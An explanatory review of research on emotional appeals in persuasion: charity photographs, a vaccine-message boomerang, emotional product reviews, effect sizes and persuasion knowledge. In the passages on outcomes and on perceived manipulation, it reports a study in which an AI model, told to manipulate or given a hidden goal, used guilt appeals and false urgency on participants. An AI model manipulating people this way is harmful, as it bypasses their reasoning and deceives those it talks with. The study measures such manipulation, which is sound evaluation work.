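# Emotional Appeals in Persuasion and When They Backfire

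## What an emotional appeal is and what it means for one to backfire

An emotional appeal is a message, or part of one, meant to persuade people by arousing a feeling. Charities print photographs of distressed children, health agencies describe what a disease does to a patient, and political campaigns try to make voters afraid or angry. Aristotle treated an audience's feelings as one of a speaker's means of persuasion. Researchers in psychology, marketing and communication now test such appeals in experiments. They have found that some appeals win agreement, some make no difference, and others leave people suspicious of the sender or further from the view the sender wanted them to adopt.

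Suppose a charity that treats malnourished children drafts one request for donations in three ways:

- "About 4,000 children in this district have severe malnutrition. Forty dollars pays for one child's treatment."
- "Amina is three. When her mother carried her into our clinic, she was too weak to cry. Forty dollars pays for one child's treatment."
- "Amina is three. When her mother carried her into our clinic, she was too weak to cry. You must not look away. Forty dollars pays for one child's treatment."

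The plain version may still upset a reader, but nobody wrote it for that purpose. Amina's story is a vivid anecdote, a concrete and emotionally engaging account of one case, used in place of general evidence or alongside it. *The Impact of Narrative Strategy on Promoting HPV Vaccination among College Students* explains that researchers often study anecdotes as a type of narrative, a category that also includes testimonials and exemplars. Researchers contrast narrative with statistics or plain exposition. "You must not look away" is controlling language, which is wording that implies the audience has no choice. It adds pressure to the request but no information about Amina or malnutrition.

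The charity could also keep its facts the same and change only the feeling they arouse, which is called affective framing. Rotterdam School of Management describes a study in which people saw a picture of a distressed or happy person next to a line about what a gift would do. One version of the line was about saving thousands of people from starving to death, and another was about giving thousands a healthy future. People gave the most when the picture and text matched in tone, whether hopeful or grim.

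Real messages mix these features. Amina's version replaces a number with a person, so a reader who gives more may be responding to the feeling, to the detail, or to one particular child. Researchers call the last of these responses the identifiable victim effect, the reported tendency to give more to one identified person than to unidentified or statistical victims.

### Three kinds of backfire

People use "backfire" for three kinds of failure. The appeal may lose its benefit, so the sender gains nothing. The audience may like the sender or the campaign less. Or the audience may move in the opposite direction from what the sender intended, which researchers call a boomerang.

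*Facial Emotion in Charity Ads* (Koutsoupia, 2026) summarises several studies in which In-Hye Kang, Marijke Leliveld and Rosellina Ferraro compared sad faces in charity advertisements with happy or neutral ones. The sad faces raised viewers' sympathy, but they also increased the sense that the advertiser was manipulating them. This cancelled the benefit of the added sympathy, and donations did not rise significantly. Viewers' attitudes toward the campaign also became more negative, although less so when the sad picture was less prominent.

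*Proattitudinal versus counterattitudinal messages* (Zhao and Fink) defines a boomerang as a shift in a belief, attitude or behaviour in the direction opposite to the one a message advocates. *The Boomerang Effect* (Byrne and Hart, 2009) reviews cases in which messages against an unhealthy or antisocial behaviour increased that behaviour or the attitude behind it.

A vaccination study gives a good example of an emotional appeal backfiring. In *Effective Messages in Vaccine Promotion*, Nyhan, Reifler and colleagues (2014) surveyed 1,759 American parents in 2011 and randomly gave each one of four messages in favour of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine or an unrelated text about feeding birds. One message was a mother's account of her infant son's stay in hospital with measles. Parents who read it became more inclined to believe that the vaccine has serious side effects. Among parents with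 the least favourable view of vaccines, an estimated 13.8% of those who read the mother's account thought such side effects very likely, compared with 7.7% of those who read about feeding birds.

Photographs of sick children also increased agreement that some vaccines cause autism. This result is less certain, because the estimated odds ratio was 1.47 with a 95% confidence interval of 1.02 to 2.13, and a ratio of 1 would mean no effect. Nyhan and colleagues suggest that both messages primed parents to think about danger, which then made the vaccine seem dangerous too. If they are right, the boomerang arose without any suspicion of the sender or resentment of pressure, so observing a boomerang is not enough to identify its cause.

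Boomerangs may also be uncommon. Flynn and Li's *The Elusive Backfire Effect* summarises research by Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter suggesting that factual corrections strengthen false beliefs less often than researchers once thought. Corrections are not emotional appeals, but this change in view is a reason to be cautious about any single study that reports a striking backfire.

Researchers who measure only one outcome can easily mistake one kind of backfire for another or miss it altogether. In the studies by Kang and her colleagues, a fundraiser who counted only donations would conclude that sad faces do no harm, and one who asked only about attitudes would conclude that the advertisements had failed. In the vaccine experiment, Nyhan and colleagues would have missed the shift in beliefs if they had measured only parents' intention to vaccinate a future child, which neither the mother's story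 nor the photographs significantly changed.

In the same study, a factual text refuting a link between vaccines and autism reduced belief in that link. But among the parents least favourable to vaccines, an estimated 45% of those who read it were very likely to vaccinate a future child, against 70% in the comparison group.

An appeal can also backfire with some people without the average showing it. CEIBS's *How donors’ regulatory focus changes the effectiveness of a sadness-evoking charity appeal* reports that sadness appeals tended to discourage giving among donors with a "prevention focus", roughly those who care most about avoiding losses and mistakes. A charity would miss this if it looked only at total donations.

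### The standard experiment

Most of the evidence comes from one kind of experiment, in which researchers randomly assign people to different versions of a message and then measure an outcome. Because the assignment is random, the groups should differ only by chance in generosity, mood and every other trait. If their outcomes differ by more than chance can explain, the message caused the difference.

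In The Conversation's *Do happy faces or sad faces raise more money*, researchers describe one such experiment, in which they showed each participant one of eight advertisements for the children's charity St. Jude's. All eight had the same text, but half showed a happy child and half a sad one. The researchers then asked participants how willing they were to support the charity. People already closely involved with charities responded better to the happy faces, while less involved people responded better to the sad ones.

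Small and Verrochi (2009) used fliers for children's cancer research and varied the child's expression. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2010), the sad faces increased donations by evoking sympathy. Kang and her colleagues did not find this increase in a similar experiment with similar material.

The conclusions we can draw from an experiment depend on what it compares. If the charity tests Amina's story against sending no appeal, it learns whether asking with a story beats not asking, but it has to test the story against the plain facts to learn whether the story adds anything. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, insist on this distinction and include only studies that compare two versions of a message. Nyhan and colleagues could make both comparisons. Their plain text about the risks of disease had no significant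 effect on beliefs about side effects, and the three messages about disease differed significantly from one another, which suggests that the mother's story had an effect that the bare facts did not.

Even a well-chosen comparison usually uses only one example of each kind of message. O'Keefe and Hoeken liken this to studying how men and women differ by comparing one man with one woman. The charity's test would show how Amina's story performs against one set of facts, but it would reveal little about stories in general.

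The three main types of outcome are attitude (how favourably people judge something), intention (what they say they will do) and behaviour (what they do). One can change without the others. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, had participants either discuss a topic with an AI model that argued for one side or read a set of one-sided cards. On public policy, people who talked with the model strengthened their belief and agreed to sign a petition more often than those who read the cards, but the researchers detected no significant difference in whether they donated part of a bonus. On finance, the model made people more willing to stake a bonus but did not significantly change their interest in seeing an adviser.

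Across many studies, though, two messages differ by about the same amount on average whether researchers measure attitude, intention or behaviour, so O'Keefe and Hoeken treat these outcomes as interchangeable. By attitude they mean attitude toward the view a message advocates, not toward the advertisement itself. The work on sad faces shows that attitude toward the advertisement can fall while donations stay level.

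### How large is an effect?

Studies use different scales, so researchers convert their results into effect sizes. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, explains the common ones. Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread around the average:

d = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / pooled standard deviation

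If readers of Amina's story rate their willingness to give at 5.0 on a seven-point scale, readers of the plain facts rate theirs at 4.4, and the standard deviation is 1.5, then d is 0.6 / 1.5 = 0.40. Hedges' g is d with a correction for small samples, which tend to exaggerate d. With 40 participants in total, g is 0.39.

The correlation r measures how strongly the outcome is related to the version people read. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relationship. For two groups of equal size, r is approximately d / √(d² + 4), so a d of 0.40 corresponds to an r of about .20.

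*A Simple, General Purpose Display of Magnitude of Experimental Effect* (Rosenthal and Rubin, 1982) offers a way to picture a correlation, r. The method multiplies r by 100, halves it, then adds the result to 50 for one group and subtracts it from 50 for the other. An r of .20 is shown as 60 people in 100 agreeing after one message and 40 in 100 after the other.

The picture is accurate only when about half of the people overall agree. Thompson and Schumacker (1997) found that it badly distorts effects when the overall rate is far from 50%. Donation rates are often that far off, because most people who receive a request do not give. If only 10 people in 100 donate overall, an r of .20 means that 16 in 100 donate in one group and 4 in 100 in the other.

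An r of .20 would be a good result in this field. O'Keefe and Hoeken pooled 1,149 studies of 30 choices that a message writer can make, including narrative or plain text, vivid or pallid wording, and strong or weak threats. The average effect of a choice was typically an r of about .10, or 55 against 45 in the even-split picture. Here r measures how much more persuasive one message is than another, not how persuasive either one is. If Amina's story and the plain facts both persuade nearly everyone, r will be close to zero.

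The same review shows how much results vary. For each choice, O'Keefe and Hoeken calculated a prediction interval, the range in which the next similar study's result should plausibly fall. For 28 of the 30 choices, that range included both positive and negative values, so a form of message that does better on average can do worse in the next campaign. A negative value here means that the other version persuaded more people, not that anyone moved away from the view advocated. Counting every negative result as a boomerang would therefore greatly overstate the number of boomerangs.

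Detecting small effects also requires large samples. An experiment needs about 780 participants for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of r = .10, but the median study in the review had 161.

### Why explanations are weaker than results

Researchers usually want to know why a message worked as well as whether it did, so they use mediation analysis, which estimates how much a message affects an outcome through an intermediate variable. Sad faces, for example, raise donations through sympathy and lower them through perceived manipulation. To measure the sympathy path, an analyst estimates how much the message changes sympathy, then how closely sympathy goes with giving among people who saw the same message, and multiplies the two. The second estimate is the weak one because, as *Causal Mediation Analysis in the Presence of Post-treatment Confounding Variables* points out, the experimenter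 randomises the message but usually cannot randomise how much sympathy each person feels. Generous people may both feel more sympathy and give more, and people who had already decided not to give may call the advertisement manipulative to justify themselves. *Investigating causal mechanisms in randomised controlled trials* gives the example of a medical trial called SARAH, in which even a moderate amount of such confounding would have reduced the estimated indirect effect to zero. Experiments that try to change the intermediate variable directly are an improvement, but Bullock, Green and Ha (2010) argue in *Yes, but what's the mechanism?* that some threats remain. A difference in donations found by randomising the message therefore deserves more trust than a mediation analysis that explains it.

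### Perceived and actual manipulation

When viewers of a sad face report that the advertiser is manipulating them, they are judging that it is trying to persuade them by unfair or inappropriate means. Researchers call this judgment inferred manipulative intent. A questionnaire can measure it but cannot show whether it is correct. A reader may suspect a trick even if Amina is a real patient and the charity describes her accurately, or trust the story completely even if the charity invented her.

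Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation by what the sender does, which is to deliberately get around someone's capacity to reason in order to influence their decision. An attempt therefore counts even when it fails. To measure attempts, they had a language model count manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency, which evaluators treat as signs of attempted manipulation. In the conversations about public policy, the AI model used at least one cue in 30.3% of its responses when instructed to use them, and in 8.8% when given only a hidden goal. The two sets of instructions did not differ significantly in how much they persuaded people. The frequency of cues is a separate measure from how manipulated the audience feels and from how much it changes its mind. A cue also doesn't prove manipulation, since a true warning can frighten people too.

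Researchers have offered three main explanations of why emotional appeals succeed or backfire. The first is that emotion persuades when it suits the subject and the audience, and fails otherwise. The second is that people resist an emotional tactic once they notice it, using their persuasion knowledge, which is their beliefs about how and why others try to persuade them. The third is that people resist pressure rather than emotion, because a threat to their freedom to choose arouses reactance, a motivation to restore that freedom. These explanations lead to different predictions about whether Amina's story will persuade more people than the statistic, whether stronger fear or guilt will turn people away, whether feeling manipulated will change what people do or only what they think of the message, and what will happen when a machine writes the story.

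## The view that emotion persuades when it suits the subject and the audience

The oldest of the three explanations is that feeling is a normal part of making up one's mind. Someone who feels nothing on reading about a malnourished child has arguably missed something about the child's situation, and a message that brings out the feeling supplies what they missed. When an emotional appeal fails, people who hold this view blame a poor match between the feeling and either the subject or the audience.

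### How a feeling becomes a decision

One mechanism is that people use their feelings as information. Someone judging a charity, a film or a vaccine could list its good and bad points, but it is quicker to ask "How do I feel about this?" and treat the answer as the judgment. The psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore developed this idea in the 1980s. The shortcut often works well, because a feeling can sum up experience that a person would struggle to put into words. It goes wrong when the feeling comes from something other than what is being judged. For example, an emotional picture in a simulated shop can change how much people spend on unrelated products.

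The same error might explain the boomerang effect that Nyhan and colleagues found, if parents took their fear from the measles story as a warning about the vaccine. In that case, a sender has to arouse the right feeling and also get the audience to connect it to the right thing.

A photograph can arouse a feeling without any argument. People tend to catch the emotion they see on another person's face, a process psychologists call emotional contagion. It happens quickly and often without their noticing.

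In *The Face of Need*, Small and Verrochi (2009) distinguish empathy, which is feeling what another person feels, from sympathy, which is concern for that person's welfare. They propose that a viewer who sees a sad child becomes a little sad too, and that this shared sadness produces sympathy, which leads the viewer to give money. A happy child's face may make the viewer happy, but it does not start the same process because being happy does not connect the viewer with a child in need.

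### Sad faces and donations

Small and Verrochi tested the idea in five experiments, one of which involved real money. In that experiment, they paid 151 students and university staff $10 each for a session of unrelated studies, then gave each a flier for a children's cancer charity and an envelope. The flier showed one of two kindergarten children with a happy, sad or neutral expression. Neither child looked ill, so differences in giving could not be due to a sickly appearance. Participants sat in private cubicles, put as much of their $10 as they liked into the envelope, and sealed it even if it was empty.

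Of the people who saw a sad face, 77.4% gave something, compared with 52.1% of those who saw a happy face and 52.0% of those who saw a neutral one. The average gift, counting people who gave nothing, was $2.49 for the sad face, $1.37 for the happy face and $1.38 for the neutral face. Among those who gave, the amount did not differ significantly between the three groups, so the sad face seems to have worked by getting more people to give. The difference in the share of donors corresponds to an r of about .25, which is large in a field where .10 is typical. But this result comes from one small experiment that used the faces of two children, and Kang and her colleagues later found no reliable rise in donations with similar material.

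The other four experiments measured sympathy, because questions about feelings can make people suspicious of a real request for money. In one of them, 130 participants rated their sympathy on a seven-point scale. The average was 4.22 after a sad face, 3.27 after a happy face and 3.39 after a neutral one. People who saw the sad face also felt sadder. When Small and Verrochi controlled for this sadness, the link between the child's expression and sympathy fell by about half and was no longer statistically significant.

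Participants seemed unaware that the child's expression had influenced them. They attributed their sympathy mainly to their own sympathetic nature and the child's age, and those who saw the sad face gave the expression no more credit than those who saw the happy one.

This evidence for contagion is weaker than the evidence that the face changed donations. Participants rated their sympathy, the supposed effect, before they rated their own mood, the supposed cause. Both scales also included the word "upset", which would make the two ratings correlate somewhat whatever the cause.

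The last experiment, with 146 people, was more direct. Some wrote about things that made them sad or happy and then saw advertisements showing children with neutral faces. Others wrote about their day and then saw advertisements showing sad or happy children. Average sympathy was 3.13 after sad writing and 3.24 after happy writing. If people treated any sadness as information about the child, sympathy should have been higher after sad writing. The faces did make a difference, with averages of 3.17 for sad children and 2.34 for happy ones. Small and Verrochi conclude that sadness has to come from the child to produce sympathy.

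Smiling may have lowered sympathy in this experiment more than sadness raised it. Sympathy was about the same for sad children as for the neutral children in the writing groups, and was lower only for happy children. But sad faces did better than neutral ones in two of the other experiments, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

#### What careful reading changes

Small and Verrochi expected the face to matter less when people thought about other information. They asked 483 participants to remember either a two-digit or a seven-digit number while they looked at the flier. The longer number left less attention for anything else. Half of the participants also read a description of the child's advanced cancer.

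Among people who were remembering the short number and read no description, average sympathy was 3.34 for the sad face and 2.52 for the happy one. The difference disappeared among those who read the description (3.56 and 3.64). Among people remembering the long number, the sad face still drew more sympathy even when they read the description (3.80 and 3.48). Small and Verrochi infer that careful reading overrides the quick response to a face, and that remembering a long number keeps people from reading carefully enough for this to happen.

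The description raised average sympathy from 2.94 to 3.63, and the facial expression then made less difference. On this evidence, Amina's expression would matter more on a poster that people glance at than in a letter that they read.

One result fits poorly with the idea that contagion is automatic, since an automatic response should not need spare attention. When there was no description to read, the sad face's advantage was 0.82 points with the short number but only 0.31 with the long one.

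Sad pictures would be useless to a charity if people avoided them outside a laboratory. In another experiment, 187 participants repeatedly chose between seeing another child from the same charity and a nature scene from a different one. Those who saw sad children chose the children's charity as often as those who saw happy or neutral children. But few charities were using sad faces at the time. Of 284 top-rated charity home pages that showed a person, Small and Verrochi found a sad expression on 8.3% and a happy one on 37.5%.

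They do not recommend making advertisements as sad as possible, because an intensely sad face may look posed and a bleak advertisement may leave people feeling helpless. They also suspect that a happy face would better suit a cheerful event, such as a sponsored race.

### Persuaders use emotion out of habit

If emotion often persuades, people who want to persuade may have learned to use it. *Persuasion, Emotion, and Language* (Rocklage, Rucker and Nordgren, 2018) tested whether wanting to persuade changes the words people choose.

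They measured emotionality with the Evaluative Lexicon, a list of adjectives that large groups of people have rated. Each adjective has a score from 0 to 9 for how emotional it is and another from 0 to 4.5 for how extreme it is, or how far it is from neutral. "Wonderful" and "perfect" are both extremely positive, with extremity scores of 3.91 and 4.16, but "wonderful" scores 6.98 for emotionality and "perfect" only 4.72. Researchers can tell whether a writer has become more emotional or has only given higher praise by averaging the scores of the adjectives in a text.

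In the first experiment, participants wrote a five-star review of a product. The researchers asked some to persuade readers to buy it and others to describe its good points. After allowing for extremity, the average emotionality was 5.48 for the persuaders and 5.38 for the others. Real five-star reviews of the same products on Amazon averaged 5.37. The shift is small, but it appeared again in a different task. People who stood to earn a dollar each time a later participant chose their favourite novel used more emotional adjectives than people with no such incentive (5.06 versus 4.71). So did people who were trying to put others off a book they disliked.

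Having to remember an eight-digit number did not reduce the effect, which suggests that people turn to emotional words without much planning. Rocklage and colleagues then tested whether people would stop using such words when emotion looked like a bad choice. In an experiment with a preregistered analysis plan, 781 people described a restaurant with three to five positive adjectives. Some believed they were writing for "The Emotionalists", a group of artists, dancers and musicians, and others for "The Society for Applied Rationality and Mathematics", a group of scientists, mathematicians and economic analysts. A separate group of 50 people had already agreed, by a wide margin, that rational appeals would work better on the scientists and emotional appeals on the artists.

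The writers hardly adjusted their language to their audience. Average emotionality was 4.26 when they wrote for artists, 4.18 for scientists and 4.17 when they knew nothing about their readers. These averages did not differ significantly, and all were higher than the 3.97 average for people who were not asked to persuade. People can say which audience prefers a rational appeal, but they still use emotional words when writing for it.

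Rocklage and colleagues did not measure whether the emotional wording persuaded anyone. They think people learn to connect emotion with persuasion from influencing others and from others' attempts to influence them. If people learn from what succeeds, their habit is slight evidence that emotional appeals work, but they could also pick it up from seeing many emotional advertisements, effective or not. The experiment with the scientists suggests that emotional appeals might misfire partly because people who use emotion by habit will also use it on the wrong audience.

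### The condition of fit

Defenders of emotional appeals therefore add the condition that the emotion has to fit. Rocklage later worked with Russell Fazio on a version of this idea that concerns the subject of the message. In *The Enhancing vs. Backfiring Effects of Positive Emotion in Consumer Reviews* (2020), they compared products that people buy for pleasure, such as films and music, with products they buy for use, such as blenders and power tools.

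The researchers analyzed 46,832 positive Amazon reviews of 516 products and looked at how many readers had marked each review as helpful. More emotional reviewers gave higher star ratings to both products bought for pleasure and products bought for practical use, but readers responded differently to the two kinds. When a review's emotionality rose by one standard deviation, the share of readers who found it helpful rose by about 1.2 percentage points for pleasure products and fell by about 2.2 points for practical ones. Both effects shrank to less than one point after the researchers controlled for differences between products and between star ratings. The effects are reliable in a sample this large, but too small for an individual reviewer to notice.

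The experiments produced larger differences. In one, 298 people each read a single review of a film, some music, a microwave or a blender. The emotional version of the film review called it "amazing" and "enjoyable", while the cooler version called it "perfect" and "beneficial". The two versions were about equally positive. Participants then answered questions on seven-point scales, with these average results:

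| Product and wording | Surprise at the review | Mistrust of the review | Likelihood of buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film or music, emotional | 2.67 | 3.09 | 4.43 |
| Film or music, cooler | 3.82 | 3.61 | 3.81 |
| Microwave or blender, emotional | 3.59 | 3.49 | 4.22 |
| Microwave or blender, cooler | 2.36 | 2.90 | 4.80 |

Rocklage and Fazio explain the pattern by what readers expect. People expect a blender review to use fairly unemotional language, so a thrilled one surprises them and they look for a reason. Most find it easier to doubt one anonymous review than to change their idea of blenders, so they rely on the review less and its praise does less to improve their opinion of the product. With films, readers expect a thrilled review, and a less emotional one seems odd.

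If mistrust is the cause, giving readers a reason to trust the review should help. In another experiment, participants trusted emotional words about a computer programming book more when they came from an expert with 20 years at a technology magazine than from an anonymous reviewer. Emotional words still did worse than unemotional ones, but by a smaller margin. Among the Amazon reviews, the difference between the two kinds of product disappeared when the reviewer used a word such as "because" or "therefore", which Rocklage and Fazio took as a sign that the reviewer had explained the reaction. However, reviewers chose whether to explain, so those reviews may have differed in other ways.

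Emotional reviews also affected choices with something at stake. Rocklage and Fazio had 209 business students read four reviews and pick one pleasure product and one useful product, which they might win in a lottery. Students had a 65% chance of choosing the pleasure product with the emotional review, but a 38% chance of choosing the useful product with the emotional review.

Rocklage and Fazio call this a backfire, but it is a mild one. The emotional blender review was less persuasive than a cooler favourable review. Because every group read a review, the experiments cannot show whether the emotional one left people with a lower opinion of the blender than no review would have.

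It is also unclear how far the result extends beyond reviews. Rocklage and Fazio cite two large studies of advertising, by Geuens and colleagues (2011) and Pham and colleagues (2013), in which emotional advertisements tended to persuade more regardless of the product. They suggest that people approach advertisements with a different mindset. If so, a rule based on the kind of product works for reviews but not for advertisements, and it may not apply to charity appeals, which are more like advertisements.

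### Fit between the message and the audience

The view's second condition is that the emotion suits the audience. *The Influence of Affective and Cognitive Appeals on Persuasion Outcomes* (Ng, See and Cheung, 2025) pooled experiments that compared appeals to feelings with appeals to beliefs, covering 29,338 people in 133 samples from 22 countries.

Appeals to feelings did slightly better overall than appeals to beliefs. The standardised mean difference, interpreted like Cohen's d, was 0.105 (95% confidence interval 0.034 to 0.176), equivalent to an r of about .05. The prediction interval ran from a sizeable advantage for beliefs (−0.655) to a large advantage for feelings (0.865), so the average barely helps predict how a particular campaign will turn out.

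Culture accounted for a little of this variation. Ng and colleagues scored each country from 0 to 100 for individualism, which is roughly how far people see themselves as separate from others rather than part of a group. The estimated advantage for feelings was 0.193 in relatively collectivistic countries and −0.033, or practically nothing, in the most individualistic ones. "Relatively collectivistic" here means a score of about 54, near the middle of the scale, because most of the studies came from the United States and other English-speaking countries. Countries also differ in many other ways, so individualism may not be the cause.

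Ng and colleagues left out stories, metaphors and messages about gains or losses, reasoning that these affect both feelings and beliefs. The charity therefore cannot use their average to judge whether Amina's story would raise more money than the plain facts.

Research on motives gives much stronger support for matching a message to its audience. *Appealing to Motivation to Change Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior* (Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues, 2022) pooled 702 experimental tests, with 206,482 participants, in which researchers matched messages to people's goals, values or needs. For example, a campaign to recruit volunteers might stress the chance to meet people when addressing those with social goals, and the benefit to society when addressing those with altruistic ones.

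Matched messages were more persuasive, with an average effect of r = .20 (95% confidence interval .18 to .22). This is twice the typical difference between two ways of writing a message, and within the range of .10 to .30 that Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues had predicted.

A charity should expect less than this, for two reasons. The effect was larger when the comparison message conflicted with people's motives, so part of the average comes from mismatched messages doing badly rather than matched ones doing well. A charity that now sends everyone the same sensible letter may gain little by tailoring it. The effect was also larger when the experimenters had created the motive themselves, for instance by prompting people to think about a particular goal, than when they had measured motives people already had, which are the ones fundraisers usually have to work with.

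The 702 tests make it likely that suiting a message to its audience helps, but they do not show that its emotion has to suit them. A message can match people's motives with hardly any emotion, for example by telling health-conscious shoppers about the fibre in a granola bar.

### Can anyone say in advance what fits?

The view that emotion persuades when it suits the subject and the audience can easily become impossible to disprove, because researchers can judge whether an appeal was suitable by whether it worked. O'Keefe (2003) warns against a general form of this mistake. He argues that researchers should define types of message by features of the message itself, because definitions based on a message's effects hinder the understanding of persuasion.

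Some of the work on fit measures it without relying on whether any review persuaded anyone. Rocklage and Fazio asked 55 people who had seen no reviews what words they would expect for pleasure products and for useful ones. The words they chose had an average emotionality of 6.08 for pleasure products and 4.34 for useful ones.

In another of their experiments, all 200 participants judged adjectives that described the same product, a hotel. Half imagined a holiday there, and half imagined stopping for one night on a car journey. As Rocklage and Fazio had predicted, more emotional adjectives made people imagining a holiday more likely to stay and people imagining a stopover less likely. The effects were small.

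Their analysis of Amazon reviews is less independent because they sorted products into the two kinds by how emotional each product's average review was. They therefore used emotional language to decide which products suit it. Comparing more and less emotional reviews within each kind reduces this problem, and they found the same pattern when they sorted the products by outside ratings instead.

Research on culture shows how fit can be used to explain a result after the fact. Ng and colleagues expected appeals to beliefs to work better than appeals to emotion in individualistic countries, on the theory that people there pay more attention to an object's own qualities and reason more by rules. The two kinds of appeal worked equally well. Ng and colleagues then suggested that people in those countries may respond according to their individual preference for emotional or factual messages, so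 that the differences average out. This may be true, and they had listed this kind of matching as a possibility at the outset. But they turned to a match with the individual after the predicted match with the culture had failed, so the new explanation needs its own test.

The studies in this section and the previous one suggest that an emotional appeal may have to suit the product, the medium, the culture, the tone of the accompanying text, and the donor's involvement with charities and concern about avoiding mistakes. When an appeal fails, defenders of this view can nearly always find one of these that it didn't suit.

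The emotion that suits the subject can also differ from the one that suits the audience. According to Small and Verrochi, a sad face suits an appeal for children with cancer, but in the St. Jude's experiment, people closely involved with charities responded better to happy faces. A children's cancer charity writing to its regular supporters can therefore cite evidence for either photograph, and it can't choose between them on the basis of fit alone.

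Rocklage has since tried to measure fit. In *Emotion as Evidence*, he describes a brand's "emotionality drift rate", which estimates how much emotion counts as evidence when people evaluate that brand. The rate comes from a type of model in which evidence builds up until a person reaches a judgment. Drawing on 1.4 million Amazon reviews and a set of persuasion experiments, he reports that the rate indicates when emotional language persuades and when it backfires. The key test is whether a rate estimated from one set of judgments can predict how new readers will respond to new messages. If it can, senders can check fit before a campaign.

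The charity could try a simpler version with Amina's story. Before printing anything, it could ask a sample of its donors how emotional they expect its letters to be, have other people rate how emotional each draft is, and write down which draft should raise the most. The Evaluative Lexicon would not help much with the drafts, because it scores adjectives and Amina's story relies on what happens to her.

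The prediction that readers will lose trust in a message that is more emotional than they expected is narrower than the claim that emotion persuades. It is similar to the claim that people resist a tactic once they notice it, but readers can lose trust without suspecting a tactic. Rocklage and Fazio asked readers whether they could rely on a review when deciding what to buy. A reader can find a gushing review of a blender useless without thinking that the reviewer meant to manipulate anyone.

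## The view that people resist an emotional tactic once they notice it

Researchers who study persuasion knowledge think many emotional appeals fail because people recognise the tactic. People learn over the years how persuaders work, and they respond differently when they recognise that someone is using their feelings to get something from them. For example, some readers of a gushing blender review wonder whether the manufacturer paid for it, and then treat the word "amazing" as evidence about the seller more than about the blender.

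### What people know about persuaders

The marketing scholars Marian Friestad and Peter Wright turned this idea into a model in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (1994). They objected that earlier theories had ignored what ordinary people know about persuaders' goals and tactics. In their model, an "agent" tries to persuade a "target".

As Nielsen, Bellger and Siems explain in *The Washing Knowledge Model*, the target draws on three kinds of knowledge. Someone who reads Amina's story knows a little about malnutrition (topic knowledge), has some opinion of the charity (agent knowledge) and knows how charities raise money, for instance that they pick one appealing child out of many (persuasion knowledge). The charity's staff have similar knowledge about malnutrition, their donors and what makes people give.

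Friestad and Wright call the target's response "coping", which need not be hostile. A donor who recognises Amina's story as a fundraising technique might ignore the letter, or look up the charity's accounts and then give.

The model's most distinctive claim is that a message changes meaning when people see a tactic in it. At first, a viewer sees a charity's photograph of a sad child as a sign that a child is suffering. Once the viewer thinks "they chose this picture to make me sad", they also see it as an attempt to influence them. Fransen, Smit and Verlegh (2015), in *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion*, point out that many people know advertisers use babies and puppies to appeal to emotions. Detecting such a tactic can lead people to resist by disputing the message's claims, discrediting the sender or objecting to the method. Fransen and colleagues link these responses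 mainly to a worry about being deceived, which they distinguish from reactance.

The model therefore predicts, as fit alone does not, that two people with the same tastes will respond differently to the same well-chosen photograph if only one of them recognises a tactic. Small and Verrochi's participants did not think the child's expression had affected their sympathy, and it may have worked partly because they did not notice it.

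### How people come to infer manipulative intent

People can notice a tactic without minding it. In 1995, Margaret Campbell studied the point at which they do mind and infer manipulative intent.

Campbell studied the devices that advertisers use to get attention. One is to delay naming the sponsor. Another is "borrowed interest", which means attracting viewers with something unrelated to the product. An advertisement that follows a lost puppy for 25 seconds and then names a brand of tyres uses both. According to Kirmani and Zhu (2007), in *Vigilant Against Manipulation*, such devices make people more likely to see the firm as manipulative, and they then judge its brand less favourably.

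Campbell explained the inference by the balance between the attention, and sometimes feeling, that viewers invest and the information or enjoyment they expect in return. If an ad makes people worry about a puppy and they learn only the name of a tyre company, they may feel that the advertiser has taken advantage of them.

By this reasoning, the charity starts with an advantage over the tyre company, because readers feel sad about Amina's situation, which is what the charity is asking them to help change. It could lose that advantage if it used her photograph to raise money for new offices.

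#### Measuring the inference

Researchers usually measure inferred manipulative intent with a questionnaire. Kirmani and Zhu asked people to rate, on a seven-point scale, how much they saw a claim as an attempt to persuade by inappropriate, unfair or manipulative means. They measured suspicion separately by asking how strongly people agreed with the statement "Before I saw the ad, I suspected the advertisement would contain undue persuasion."

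Questions like these may make people think of manipulation, so Kirmani and Zhu also asked participants to write down what they had thought while looking at the advertisement. They then counted the suspicious thoughts, such as "I don't believe a study done by the company".

They used these measures in an experiment with 129 students, who saw an advertisement for a Calan digital camera. The advertisement cited a study in which consumers had rated the camera's pictures above those of its competitors. Some students read that the magazine *Consumer Reports* had run the study, and others read that Calan had. The advertisement either named the competitors or referred vaguely to "the leading brand", which could make readers wonder what the company was hiding.

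Before seeing the advertisement, half of the students wrote about their hopes and half about their duties. Writing about duties is a standard way to produce a prevention focus, in which people concentrate on avoiding mistakes. The students then rated the brand on seven-point scales, with these average results:

| Source of the study and comparison | Brand rating after writing about hopes | Brand rating after writing about duties |
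|---|---|---|
| *Consumer Reports*, named competitors | 4.33 | 4.30 |
| *Consumer Reports*, "the leading brand" | 4.41 | 3.23 |
| Calan, "the leading brand" | 2.89 | 3.21 |

The low ratings when Calan ran its own study are weak evidence that suspicion played a role. A company's own study is poorer evidence than an independent one, so even an unsuspecting reader would have less reason to admire the camera.

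The ratings for the vague comparison from *Consumer Reports* are more informative because both groups read the same advertisement. Students who had written about duties rated the brand more than a point lower than those who had written about hopes, and recorded more suspicious thoughts, an average of 1.00 against 0.17. The two groups did not differ significantly in how involved they felt or how many thoughts they had overall, so the students thinking about duties seem to have been looking for different things rather than reading more carefully. When Kirmani and Zhu made people suspicious beforehand in another experiment, those thinking about hopes reacted much like those thinking about duties.

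Donors with a prevention focus may be quicker to see a sad photograph as a trick, which could explain why sadness appeals tended to discourage them from giving, as CEIBS reported. However, Kirmani and Zhu's camera advertisement contained no emotional appeal, so testing this explanation would require repeating the experiment with a charity's photographs.

### Why busy people notice less

Recognising a hidden motive takes mental effort, because people have to stop considering what the persuader is saying and ask why. In 2000, Margaret Campbell and Amna Kirmani tested whether people do this less when their minds are occupied. They compared shoppers who were busy talking with a salesperson to onlookers who had nothing else to do.

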